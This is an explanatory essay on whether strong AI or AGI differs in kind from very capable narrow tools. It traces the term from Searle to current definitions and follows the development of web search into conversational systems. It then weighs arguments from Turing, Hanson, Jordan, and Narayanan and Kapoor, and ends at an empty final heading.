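# Would strong AI be different in kind from very capable narrow tools?

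## What do "strong AI" and "narrow AI" mean, and what is in dispute?

Engineers use "strong AI" to mean a machine with general intelligence at or above the human level. Such a machine could do roughly the range of mental work that a person can, including work nobody had prepared it for. Narrow AI is a system that performs one task or a small fixed set of tasks, however well. Chess programs and spam filters are examples. Strong AI is now called artificial general intelligence (AGI), although researchers define AGI in several ways.

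People disagree about whether strong AI would be different in kind from a very capable narrow tool. Some hold that once anyone can easily use a computer system by talking to it, the notion of strong AI adds nothing. Others reply that certain tasks, such as reliably telling which people are threatening, need genuine general intelligence. The disagreement is partly about words rather than machines, because the meaning of "strong AI" has changed since the term first appeared.

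### From Searle's question to AGI

The philosopher John Searle introduced the term "strong AI" to name a claim about minds. *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) distinguishes it from weak AI, the view that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind. For example, a psychologist might write a theory of memory as a program, run it, and compare its mistakes with people's. Strong AI is the view that a computer with the right program "really is a mind", that it literally understands things, and that its program thereby explains how humans understand them. Searle had no objection to weak AI but set out to refute strong AI.

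Searle took as his example programs by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories, such as a visit to a restaurant. In one story, a man receives a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, a person will answer no, though the story doesn't say, and Schank's programs could give answers of this sort too. Supporters of strong AI held that the machine understood the story. Searle denied it, using a thought experiment about a person who knows no Chinese and answers Chinese questions by following rules. Strong AI in Searle's sense requires understanding, regardless of how many tasks a machine can do. A program that could discuss only restaurants would qualify if it really understood them, while a machine that could do every human job would not if it understood nothing.

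Later writers used "strong AI" to mean AI with broad abilities. According to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used it for something close to what people now call AGI, with "narrow AI" as its opposite. In 2005, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson wrote about "strong AI" or "human-level artificial intelligence", meaning systems that could do the tasks people are paid to do. The meaning of "weak AI" changed too. The Open University's introductory course *Machines, minds and computers* describes it as building practical systems that do clever things, though one that is good at chess may be useless at checkers. This newer usage keeps little of Searle's meaning, which was a way of doing psychology.

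The term "artificial general intelligence" has a separate origin. Its first known use is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which discusses how new technologies might set off an arms race. Gubrud meant systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain that could acquire general knowledge, reason with it, and take over almost any part of industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to be conscious, as long as they could replace human brains in jobs such as running a mine or planning a battle.

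A few years later, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial and asked friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel dates this to about 2002, but *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper co-written by Legg, gives 2001. Goertzel avoided "strong AI" because philosophers already used that term in Searle's sense, and because he thought its opposite, "weak AI", was insulting to systems like the chess computer Deep Blue.

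The new name has no agreed definition. In their book, Goertzel and Pennachin required "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" as well as the ability to solve varied and unfamiliar problems. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses the term in its charter to mean "highly autonomous systems" that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) trace the disagreement to values, because whoever defines AGI has to decide which abilities are worth having. For example, they have to decide whether a machine that cannot make coffee in a stranger's kitchen lacks anything important.

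### Four properties under one name

"Strong AI" runs together four properties that a machine can have separately: breadth, level of skill, acting on its own, and having a mind.

Breadth, or generality, is the range of tasks and situations that a system can handle. Level of skill is how well it does any one of them. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can do nothing else. The first large language models were barely articulate but could respond on almost any subject that people write about. Musser used this pair to show that the two properties are independent in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, written in September 2026 after OpenAI had suggested that AGI might have arrived. A calculator is arguably not AI, and *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) classifies it as "Narrow Non-AI". AlphaGo, the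 DeepMind program that defeated leading human players of the board game Go, is an AI system that also combines great skill with little breadth.

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. In training, the network receives passages from books and web pages and estimates which word comes next. A procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly so that the network would give the actual next word a higher probability. After a vast number of these corrections, developers usually train the model further on examples of good replies, so that it answers a question instead of continuing it. To write, the model produces a word (or a piece of one), adds it to the text so far, and repeats. Predicting words well requires considerable knowledge of the world, as Musser explains, so the task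 is broader than playing chess, though it may look just as narrow. Grammar alone is not enough to continue a sentence about tides or tax law, for example. Today's conversational systems are built on these models and can also use other programs for tasks they do poorly.

Breadth and skill are independent, but a claim about breadth still needs to specify a level of skill. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a chosen standard, such as the median skilled adult. The same machine can therefore be broad by a low standard and narrow by a high one. In 2023 they rated chatbots as competent at short essays and simple coding and weaker at most other things. Breadth also involves learning. Goertzel (2023) observes in *Generative AI vs. AGI* that people usually have to reprogram or reconfigure a narrow system when its context or goal changes slightly,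 whereas humans adapt to many such changes by themselves.

Autonomy is also distinct from generality. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) place AI agents on a range from highly specialised to general-purpose, and treat autonomy, the capacity to act without outside direction or control, as another dimension. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) adopts the same scheme. A thermostat can run a heating system all winter unsupervised, but it does only one thing. A chatbot that only answers questions may cover most of what humans have written down, while its user takes every action.

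The remaining criterion is having a mind, which is what Searle meant by "strong AI". Most engineering definitions leave it out. Morris and colleagues do so because scientists have no agreed method for telling whether a machine is conscious. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) leaves it out because the question offers engineers no falsifiable test. The criterion still comes up in ordinary conversation. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that many people now use "AGI" to mean either an intelligence far above the human level or a machine with a soul or consciousness.

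### The two arguments

The case that strong AI is a superfluous notion can be called the sufficiency argument, since it rests on the claim that an easily used conversational tool is enough:

1. People want AI so that they can get answers and have work done.
2. A system that they can use easily, by talking to it in ordinary language, gives them that.
3. A further notion is worth having only if it marks some further difference that matters to the people who use the machine.
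4. Once such a conversational system exists, "strong AI" marks no further difference of that kind.

Therefore the notion of strong AI adds nothing.

Published arguments resemble this one but do not quite match it. Goldfeder and colleagues maintain that an intelligence need not be general to be extremely useful, but they mean specialised systems that beat humans at particular tasks, not systems that are easy to talk to. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) defends judging AGI by performance on pragmatic grounds: if a system does expert-grade work across a wide span of paid jobs, demanding some extra ingredient of generality "looks like metaphysics". That defence starts from a system that is already broad, whereas the sufficiency argument starts from one that is easy to use. Ease of use is a property of the interface, so a calculator that took spoken questions would be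 easier to use but no broader. The sufficiency argument therefore depends heavily on its second premise, which holds only if the system behind the conversation can do most of what people ask of it.

The opposing case, the necessity argument, starts from particular tasks:

1. Some important tasks turn on facts that nobody can list in advance. Whether a person is threatening may depend on a private joke, an old grudge, a local custom or a stage prop.
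2. A narrow system copes only with the kinds of case for which its design or its training has equipped it.
3. Cases of other kinds will keep turning up, and the narrow system will get many of them wrong.

Therefore no system can do these tasks reliably without general intelligence, and "strong AI" marks a real difference in what machines can do.

Computer scientists call a task AI-complete if they believe that only a machine with general intelligence could solve it, so the argument amounts to saying that judging threats is AI-complete. Even if its premises are true, the argument leaves open whether general intelligence is enough for the task, since people have it and may still judge strangers badly. A task that needs breadth also may not need strong AI. It might call for wide knowledge of human life but only middling skill, and then a broad system well short of the human level overall could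 do it.

### Three readings of "qualitatively different"

Goertzel's "core AGI hypothesis" is that creating and studying broad systems with a strong ability to generalise is "at bottom qualitatively different" from creating and studying narrower ones. Most researchers in the community that grew up around the AGI conferences have worked on some version of this hypothesis, but the wider field has reached no consensus. "Qualitatively different" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

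The claim that strong AI is different in kind may mean that it could do tasks that no narrow tool can do. The necessity argument relies on this reading, but the claim has to be more specific, because a machine that did nothing except reliably identify threatening people would be narrow by definition. The claim must be that nobody could build such a machine without putting general intelligence inside it. That is a claim about what the task requires, and one can test it by looking at what sort of system eventually did the tasks that people once thought needed general intelligence.

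Or it may mean that strong AI would work differently inside. Two machines might give the same answers, one by understanding the question and the other by some cruder method. Searle's strong AI is the extreme form of this idea. Burnell and colleagues, like Morris and colleagues, deliberately define the abilities they measure by what a system can accomplish, regardless of how it does so. This makes measurement easier, but it does not show that the inner difference is unreal or unimportant. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that whether a machine needs human-like processes to get human-like results is an empirical question, which a definition should not settle in advance. Inner workings could also matter in practice, if a machine that uses the cruder method fails where the other would not.

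On a third reading, strong AI would behave differently because it acts. A tool reports answers and leaves its user to act on them, while an agent pursues a goal by acting itself, and may take several actions with serious consequences before anyone notices. This difference could be large even between two systems with the same knowledge and skill. It doesn't depend on breadth, since a narrow trading program can act and a broad chatbot may only reply. OpenAI's definition and the one in Goertzel and Pennachin's book include autonomy, so someone who uses those definitions will expect AGI to behave unlike a tool. Someone who defines AGI by breadth alone doesn't have that reason to expect it.

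Whether the difference is real and whether the concept is useful are separate questions. Suppose Searle was right that understanding is something beyond producing the right answers, and suppose it never changed what a machine did. The difference between a machine with understanding and one without would then be fundamental, but it wouldn't matter to a company choosing software. A concept can also be useful without marking an abrupt change. People don't change abruptly when they turn eighteen, but the law relies on the concept of an adult. Morris and colleagues treat the approach to AGI as a series of levels with no single endpoint, and still want the levels so that regulators and developers can compare systems and assess risks. Goertzel, who calls the human level "an arbitrary point", compares AGI to life: biologists have no crisp definition of life, but they still study viruses.

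## How did search become conversational, and is such a system still narrow?

The sufficiency argument depends on a system that people can talk to easily and that can do most of what they ask. Web search is a good case for checking whether these two qualities go together, because its users have always asked about every subject and, since the 1990s, have gone from typing keywords to holding a conversation.

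The question "Who was the first ruler of Russia?" shows how the systems differ. Answering it takes enough grammar to see that "first" goes with "ruler", and knowledge of the world, including who has ruled and when. It also takes a guess at what the asker wants, because several answers are defensible, and a student of the Vikings may want a different one from a reader of today's news. By tradition, a Viking chieftain called Rurik took power in Novgorod in 862, long before there was a country called Russia. Ivan the Terrible became the first crowned tsar in 1547, and Boris Yeltsin became the first president in 1991.

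### Matching words and ranking pages

A keyword search engine begins with an index like the one at the back of a book, listing the pages on which each word appears. When someone types a query, the engine looks up each word, finds the pages that appear in every list, and ranks them. Rare words count for more than common ones. A standard formula gives a word the weight log(N/n), where N is the number of pages in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. With logarithms to base 10, a word that appears on every page has a weight of 0, and a word that appears on one page in a thousand has a weight of 3. In the Russia question, "of" and "the" count for almost nothing, so the ranking depends mostly on "ruler" and "Russia".

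On the web, thousands of pages might match a query about equally well. In Academy of Achievement's *Larry Page*, Google's co-founder recalls that a search for "Stanford" used to bring up random pages that mentioned the university. Page had started collecting the web's links in late 1995 without knowing what to do with them, and found that ranking pages by their links put them in the order people would expect. The method, PageRank, gives each page a score that depends on the pages linking to it:

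score of p = (1 − d)/N + d × (the sum, over every page q that links to p, of q's score divided by the number of links on q)

N is again the number of pages, and d is a constant, usually about 0.85. A link from an important page raises a page's score more than one from an obscure page, and a page with many links passes on only a little of its score through each. The engine starts with equal scores and repeats the calculation until they settle. The final score is the chance that someone who clicks links at random, and occasionally jumps to a random page, will be on page p.

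For the Russia question, such an engine would probably have ranked some histories of Russia near the top, without parsing the sentence or knowing any history. Word matching alone could not have distinguished these from a page about the first Russian ruler to visit England, which contains the same words. The knowledge came from the people who wrote the pages, and much of the judgement about which pages matter came from the people who linked to them. The user would then have read a few of the histories and found that the answer depends on what counts as Russia.

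This arrangement suits many searches. Karen Sparck Jones, the Cambridge computer scientist who introduced the weighting of rare words, defended it before the web took off. In *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Information Retrieval* (1991), she argued that indexing and matching documents is properly shallow work that generally needs no AI. She thought people usually want to find out about something rather than get one fact. But she thought AI would be needed to replace the librarian who helped them put their request into words. In her example, a passenger at a station asks for the platform of the London train. A helpful clerk would reply that the 11.30 has been cancelled because of a derailment, and that the 12.30 probably will be too. To give that answer, the clerk has to guess that the passenger wants to reach London soon, and to know that derailments block lines for a long time. Sparck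 Jones called it "quite unrealistic" to automate such help for requests of every kind.

As late as 2007, Google's director of research, Peter Norvig, saw little to gain from letting people type whole questions. He told Greene (2007) in *Q&A* that "What is the capital of France?" gets no better results than "capital of France". Google was instead working on words and phrases, so that its engine would treat "Vegas" as "Las Vegas" but not "York" as "New York". According to Search Engine Land's *Google’s Research Director Peter Norvig On ‘The Future Of Search’*, Norvig placed full-sentence answers to full-sentence questions at the far end of natural-language search. Google did not yet offer them, and Norvig thought people did not want the burden of writing a sentence for most questions.

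### What the builders of search expected

Google's founders nevertheless expected search to eventually become AI. "Artificial intelligence would be the ultimate version of Google," Page said in an interview that Fortune (2025) dates to October 2000. He said the ultimate search engine would understand everything on the web and exactly what the user wanted. According to O'Reilly's *Google Speaks*, Page told an audience at Stanford in May 2002 that Google would fulfil its mission only when its search engine was "AI-complete".

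Sceptical developers of early search engines thought it would take a very long time to build one that matched meanings instead of words. Such an engine would have to work out what any document was about, in any style or dialect, do the same for any query, and compare the two. On this view, intelligent search was among the hardest problems in AI, and a program that could do it would also pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse so well that a judge cannot tell it from a person.

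Craig Silverstein, Google's technology director, took the reference librarian as the standard. In a 2004 interview that the linguist Mark Liberman discussed on Language Log, Silverstein guessed that computers would need another 200 to 300 years to reach it. Librarians find out what people want through a "reference interview". Karl Fast (2002), writing to a mailing list about the future of search, described this as a gentle back-and-forth and said that people very rarely start by asking for exactly what they want. According to The Noisy Channel (2008), a blog about search, the interview ends once the user confirms that the librarian has provided the right information. A librarian might answer the Russia question by asking what it was for.

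Norvig jokingly gave a much shorter estimate. Goertzel (2007), in *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?*, recalls how Norvig introduced a talk Goertzel gave at Google. Page had supposedly asked whether the company should do something about strong AI, so Norvig had entered "Human-level intelligence" in the planning software for 2030. Goertzel came away thinking that Google was building narrow AI and that its mixture of "great coding + lots of data" would never produce AGI. Page had predicted that AI would take a lot of computation but not especially clever algorithms, and he was closer to the truth, at least about conversation. Large language models came from huge amounts of data and computation, and they could converse on almost any subject less than twenty years after Silverstein's guess.

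### Looking up the answer

Wolfram Alpha, a website launched in 2009, gives answers instead of listing web pages. Its staff maintain tables of checked data on countries, chemicals and many other subjects. The program turns a question into a query on those tables, which might specify a country, a property of that country and a date, and then looks up or calculates the result.

*Search Engines and Oracles*, a 2014 forum post, reports that the program answered "Vladimir Putin" when asked who was the first ruler of Russia. A commenter noticed that the program displayed its interpretation of the question as "Russia", "Ruler" and "July 1, 2014". It had either taken "first" to mean the first of the month or ignored the word and used the current date. Either way, it looked up who ruled Russia on 1 July 2014, and Putin is the correct answer to that question.

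This was a failure of grammar, and there were others. When a commenter entered "first king of Russia", the program gave the country's area in "ancient kings", which it apparently treated as a unit of measurement. A request for the prime minister of Germany produced statistics about American clergy, presumably because clergy are also called ministers. The program chose rulers by title, so it named Germany's ceremonial president, Joachim Gauck, instead of the chancellor, Angela Merkel. Better grammar would not have been enough to avoid that mistake, because the program needed to know how Germany is governed.

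A program with perfect grammar and a complete list of rulers would still have had to decide what the asker meant by Russia. One commenter pointed out that this includes whether to count Kievan Rus, the medieval state centred on Kyiv. Another wanted an engine that would begin its reply with "That depends on what you mean by", as human experts do.

### Watson's candidates and confidence

IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson collected many possible answers and compared the evidence for each, whereas Wolfram Alpha had looked for the one correct entry in a table.

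It began by analysing the question to find out what sort of thing the answer should be, which in the Russia example is a ruler. It then ran many searches over a stored library of encyclopaedias, news and other text, and drew candidate answers from the results. For the Russia question these might have included Rurik, Ivan the Terrible and Yeltsin. Next it looked for evidence about each candidate, for example by putting the name into the question and searching for passages that resembled "Rurik was the first ruler of Russia". Dozens of small programs scored this evidence. One might check whether the candidate was a ruler at all, and another whether the dates fitted. A statistical model then combined the scores into a level of confidence, in roughly this way:

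confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …))

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the scores, and the w's are weights showing how much each score matters. IBM's engineers had fitted the weights and the constant b to old quiz questions with known answers. Watson pressed the buzzer only if the confidence for its best candidate was high enough.

Watson's method used grammar and a great deal of knowledge, but it hardly needed to guess what anyone wanted, because *Jeopardy!* clues are written to have one right answer. Given the Russia question, Watson would probably have spread its confidence over several names and offered the top one. It had no way to ask which Russia the person meant.

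Watson also shows that a system can cover many subjects without being able to do many tasks. It could answer clues about opera, rivers or chemistry, but it could not play a simple board game unless programmers wrote new code for it. That makes it narrow, though much less narrow than a chess computer.

### Language models that search

Search engines also began to match meanings more directly. A neural network can turn a passage into a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The engine converts the question the same way and fetches the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. Google demonstrated the idea in Talk to Books, which answered questions with passages from books. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Releases Tool to Show Off Natural Language Search Capabilities*, Google claimed that the tool did not rely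 on keyword matching at all. Users still had to read the passages and work out the answer.

In 2021 the Google researcher Don Metzler and colleagues proposed handing that work to a language model, which would answer questions in a two-way conversation much as a human expert might. MIT Technology Review described the proposal the following year, when Google had no plans yet to turn the research into products. Conversational search systems now commonly combine a language model with a search engine:

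1. The model reads the conversation so far and writes one or more search queries.
2. The search engine finds passages by their words, their vectors or both.
3. The system adds these passages to the text that the model has in front of it.
4. The model composes an answer word by word. The passages make it more likely to write what they contain, and it can link to them as sources.
5. If something is missing, the model can write another query and search again, or ask the user a question.

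For the Russia question, the model might search for the founding of Kievan Rus and for the first tsar, then reply that Rurik is the traditional answer, Ivan the Terrible was the first tsar, and Yeltsin was the first president. If the user then writes, "I meant since the Soviet Union," the model has to recognise this as a correction to the earlier question and settle on Yeltsin. That step takes grammar, knowledge of history and a guess at the user's purpose. The same network supplies all three, whereas Watson's engineers had built separate components for a quiz. The model can also translate its explanation of who Rurik was into French or turn it into a bedtime story.

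Some researchers thought this was the wrong direction for search. *MIT Technology Review* quoted Matthias Hagen, who studies search engines: "The answer to most questions is 'It depends.'" Google had already been showing short direct answers above its links. It had answered the query "What is the ugliest language in India?" with Kannada, which tens of millions of people speak. The criticism applies most clearly to single short answers like this one. A language model can explain that a question has a false premise or several answers, though it doesn't always. Hagen's colleague Benno Stein doubted that most users would want to read different arguments, since few even look at the second page of results.

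### Is language an "AGI-complete" task?

Agüera y Arcas argues that a machine that has mastered language already has breadth. According to Musser, Agüera y Arcas suggests that language is an "AGI-complete" task. Text can be about anything, so the set of things one can ask a language model to do "becomes open-ended". He made a similar case in a 2023 essay with Norvig, who had seen little advantage in typed questions sixteen years earlier. They argued that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do.

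The idea is plausible because almost any mental task can be written as a text to continue. A program that always continued "417 plus 386 is" correctly, whatever the numbers, would have to be able to add. Similarly, to translate "lock" correctly in a sentence about a boat going through one, a translator has to know that boats go through canal locks, not door locks. In 2007 a reader of Goertzel's post complained that Google Translate had used *cerradura*, the Spanish word for a door lock, in such a sentence.

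However, the argument works only for a program that predicts text very well. Real models predict some kinds of text better than others, and a model can write a fluent sentence that ends in the wrong number. Fluency is evidence of broad knowledge, but it does not guarantee skill in every subject. The argument also leaves out tasks that nobody can do in words alone, such as fixing a pipe.

Musser raises an objection from neurology. People with brain damage can lose the ability to speak or understand words and still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Language is a distinct faculty in humans, so mastering it might not bring the others with it. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models differ from brains because their linguistic and reasoning abilities are not cleanly separated. The patients also show only that reasoning can survive without language, whereas the claim about language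 models is that language brings reasoning with it. A person who could talk sensibly about any subject but could not reason about it would be stronger evidence against that claim. Even then, giving a language model tasks would be a better way to find out what it can do than studying patients.

Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet. Bach would expect it to learn much better than a person while reading far less. This is a serious objection to how language models acquire their breadth, but it matters less to someone who wants to ask the same system about tides and tax law.

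### How often are the answers wrong?

A system that can talk about anything can also be wrong about anything. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess when they do not know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests their recall of facts in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and defines a "hallucination rate":

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

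Suppose a model gets 60 out of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines to answer 30. Its hallucination rate is 10/40, or 25%, although only 10 of the 70 answers it gave were wrong.

In autumn 2026 the lowest hallucination rate was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, followed by 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% in September at its highest effort setting, down from 92% for its predecessor. When the test appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models gave more right answers than wrong ones. The best of them, Gemini 3 Pro, still had a rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the figures from the two years are only roughly comparable.

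People can talk to any of these models in ordinary language, but some models guess many times more often than others, and a user cannot tell which ones from how easily the conversation flows. A low guessing rate does not prove wide knowledge, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. The highest accuracy on the test was 68%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

Companies also publish test results for their own models, and these can change after release. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that OpenAI had boosted some of Astra's metrics and continued to change others after launch.

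A system that searches can make up for some gaps in recall, but it can also misreport what it finds. The European Broadcasting Union found in 2025 that AI assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of the cases it evaluated, according to Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics. The assistants tested ran on models that are now out of date. Someone using keyword search would at least have opened the news story. The information scientist Chirag Shah told MIT Technology Review that people already trusted search results uncritically, and that conversation made this worse. A composed answer can hide where its information came from and whether the sources disagreed.

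### Interface or capability?

Accepting ordinary sentences, typed or spoken, is a feature of the interface that narrow systems can have. The linguist Emily Bender, a critic of conversational search, uses a voice assistant to convert measurements in recipes. Wolfram Alpha also accepted whole sentences, though it often misinterpreted them. In a 2013 interview, Amit Singhal, who worked on Google's search engine, outlined a plan for a "conversational" search engine that Lifeboat Foundation describes as deliberately more limited than a machine that could pass the Turing test.

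It is much harder to build a system that can follow whatever the user says next. Understanding even a short question can require knowing about medieval history, how countries are governed, or why the person is asking. In 1991, Sparck Jones thought that automatic helpers were reasonable in specialised fields, where the task had natural limits, but unrealistic for general needs, and she was about right. Meeting general needs took language models trained on text about nearly everything. A narrow system can therefore converse easily about a fixed subject, but not about whatever the user brings up, which requires breadth.

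A conversational search system that can explain a lease, translate a letter and find the mistake in a proof is broad, at least by a modest standard of skill. One could still call it narrow because it only answers questions, but that description suited Watson, whose answers were mostly names, better than it suits a system that handles such varied requests. Being broad does not make the system strong AI, which would need human-level skill across that range. A system that makes up answers to half the questions it can't answer correctly falls short of what we expect from a reference librarian.

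## Does easy conversation make the notion of strong AI superfluous?

A system that can follow a conversation wherever the user takes it already has much of the breadth that people had in mind when they spoke of strong AI. The notion is superfluous only if whatever such a system still lacks makes no difference to its users. Several ideas about AI could support this claim, though most of their proponents were making some other point. Turing treated conversation as the test. Others expect people to supply whatever the machine lacks, or regard AI as a technology like print or electricity. More recently, heads of AI companies have complained that the term no longer measures anything.

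### Turing's test of conversation

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing dismissed the question "Can machines think?" as "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He replaced it with what is now called the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with both a person and a machine. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling them apart after five minutes. Machines took longer than that to reach this level, but they have now well exceeded it. When Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute games in 2025, interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to play a particular character, as the human 73% of the time.

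Turing's game resembles the sufficiency argument in that only the machine's conversation counts, not what the machine is. But his interrogator is trying to tell the machine from a person. In Turing's examples, the interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a chess move, and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. Turing liked the question-and-answer format because it could cover almost any field of human activity. Ordinary users test much less. Someone who asks for a pancake recipe and gets a good one learns that the machine is easy to use, but not whether it can add.

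The game therefore doesn't require strong AI in Searle's sense, since the interrogator never has to decide whether the machine has a mind. But to keep winning against a determined interrogator, a machine would need to be strong AI in the engineering sense, with broad human-level ability, at least in whatever people can check by typing. Five minutes of conversation can test only a little of this ability. It won't show whether the machine could manage a building project for a year, which is the sort of thing people want to know when they ask about AGI.

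### Leaving the general work to people

Robin Hanson (1997), who later became a professor of economics, suggested in *Is Software Generality Overrated?* that people and machines might instead divide the work. He sent this post to the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology, three days after Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue was a fairly specialised program, and its win was another long-awaited milestone. Hanson had no doubt that software could one day be as general as a human, but wondered how long the costs would delay it.

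Hanson thought making software more general would bring little benefit because people already had more general ability than they used. They can learn a wide variety of things, yet many spend all day on one narrow task and wish they didn't. He also saw large drawbacks. General software would run more slowly and take longer to write, test and maintain, and programmers would have to write down the huge amount of common sense that people rely on. So people might keep the most general reasoning for themselves and give computers the routine tasks. People would also get better at general reasoning and might eventually enhance their own brains, so AI might never replace them in that work.

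Hanson vaguely remembered a British panel that had reached a similar conclusion in the early 1970s. He was probably thinking of James Lighthill's 1973 report. Lighthill approved of automating particular tasks and of using computers to study the brain, but was disappointed by the attempt to connect the two through general-purpose robots.

The costs have since changed. Language models learned much of common sense from existing books and web pages, so nobody had to write it down specially for computers. A single general model can also be cheaper to maintain than several specialised ones. OpenAI pulled back from its video generator, Sora, because it was expensive and relied on a separate line of technology. According to R&D World, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that two diverging systems are "very hard to sustain" when computing power is limited, and wanted one model that the company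 could adapt slightly for each use.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disagrees. He told an audience at the Royal Society in 2025 that "maybe we don't need AGI right now", and named AlphaFold 3, which only predicts the structures of biological molecules, as his favourite AI system. A specialised system can be worth building for one valuable, well-defined problem. Hanson's argument holds only if the same is true of routine work in general, but OpenAI is betting on the general model, at least for office work.

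Even when the division of labour succeeds, the user still does the general part of the work. Suppose a café owner has one program that does the accounts, another that translates menus and a third that predicts sales. When takings fall, the third program predicts that they will keep falling. The owner knows that the council has dug up the street and that the customers will be back in a month. Together, the owner and the programs can deal with nearly anything that comes up, but only because the owner can. A conversational system that understood roadworks would do better than these programs, but someone would still have to think to tell it about the street.

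Whether a person has to stay matters to anyone who runs a café or works in one. The sufficiency argument's fourth premise, that "strong AI" marks no further difference that matters, is therefore false as long as the user is supplying something the machine can't. Hanson also needed the notion of strong AI. He expected the "generality boundary between computer and human reasoning" to move slowly, which is a forecast about when strong AI will arrive.

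### Augmentation, print and electricity

The statistician and machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan thought that trying to imitate humans distracted people from more useful work. In *Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet* (2018), he contrasted "human-imitative AI" with "intelligence augmentation", meaning services such as search and translation that extend what people can do. He also wanted better "intelligent infrastructure", the networks of data and devices behind medicine, transport and commerce. In his view, imitating humans successfully was neither necessary nor sufficient for solving the important problems in augmentation and infrastructure.

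Jordan's main example was an ultrasound during his wife's pregnancy. A geneticist noticed white spots around the fetus's heart, which are a marker for Down syndrome, and put the risk at 1 in 20. A further test, amniocentesis, would have settled the question but had roughly a 1 in 300 chance of killing the fetus. Jordan traced the figures to a British study from a decade earlier and found that the hospital's scanner had a higher resolution than the one in the study, so the spots were probably noise. When he told the geneticist, she realised why diagnoses had gone up after the new machine arrived. The couple declined the test and had a healthy daughter.

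Jordan concluded that medicine needed systems that keep track of where data came from and whether it applies to the patient. This is sensible, and building such systems doesn't require an artificial human. But the example also shows how much the person contributes. The hospital had a working scanner, published statistics and a trained geneticist, yet nobody noticed the mistake until one of the parents, who happened to be a statistician, caught it. A narrow tool can check for a problem like this once someone has noticed it, but noticing it took wider knowledge.

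Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) that it is a mistake to think of such models as intelligent agents. They compare the models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all help people use information that many others have gathered. For example, a market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, and people can use it without thinking of the market as a person. Language models similarly condense and reorganise what people have written.

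This explains well where a model's knowledge comes from, but leaves open what the model can do with it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra helped improve a result about the gaps between prime numbers, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026), and a library does not prove theorems. Farrell and colleagues could reply that markets also produce knowledge that none of the traders had. But then a cultural technology can do new work, and we still need to ask how many kinds of work it can do and how well.

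Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet, and to spread as gradually. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing new methods, building products, and changing how organisations work, which is much slower. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they rearranged the whole factory around them, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of directing and supervising AI. They don't think that reaching any particular level of ability would suddenly produce large economic effects, so they deny that AGI is a milestone.

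They could be right about the speed even if a general machine were very different from a narrow one, but the speed may itself depend on generality. Electric motors couldn't redesign factories, so people had to. If a machine could do most of the reorganising, one cause of delay would weaken, although laws, habits and distrust would remain. Narayanan has accepted a version of this point. In a 2025 discussion in the magazine *Asterisk*, he said he would change his assessment considerably if a fairly general-purpose assistant worked out of the box within a year or so. OpenAI presented Astra as something like that in September 2026. In a video, it formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while searching for food and booking a tennis court. Fried cautioned that it remained to be seen how well the model would do such things outside a demonstration.

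### Does the term still measure anything?

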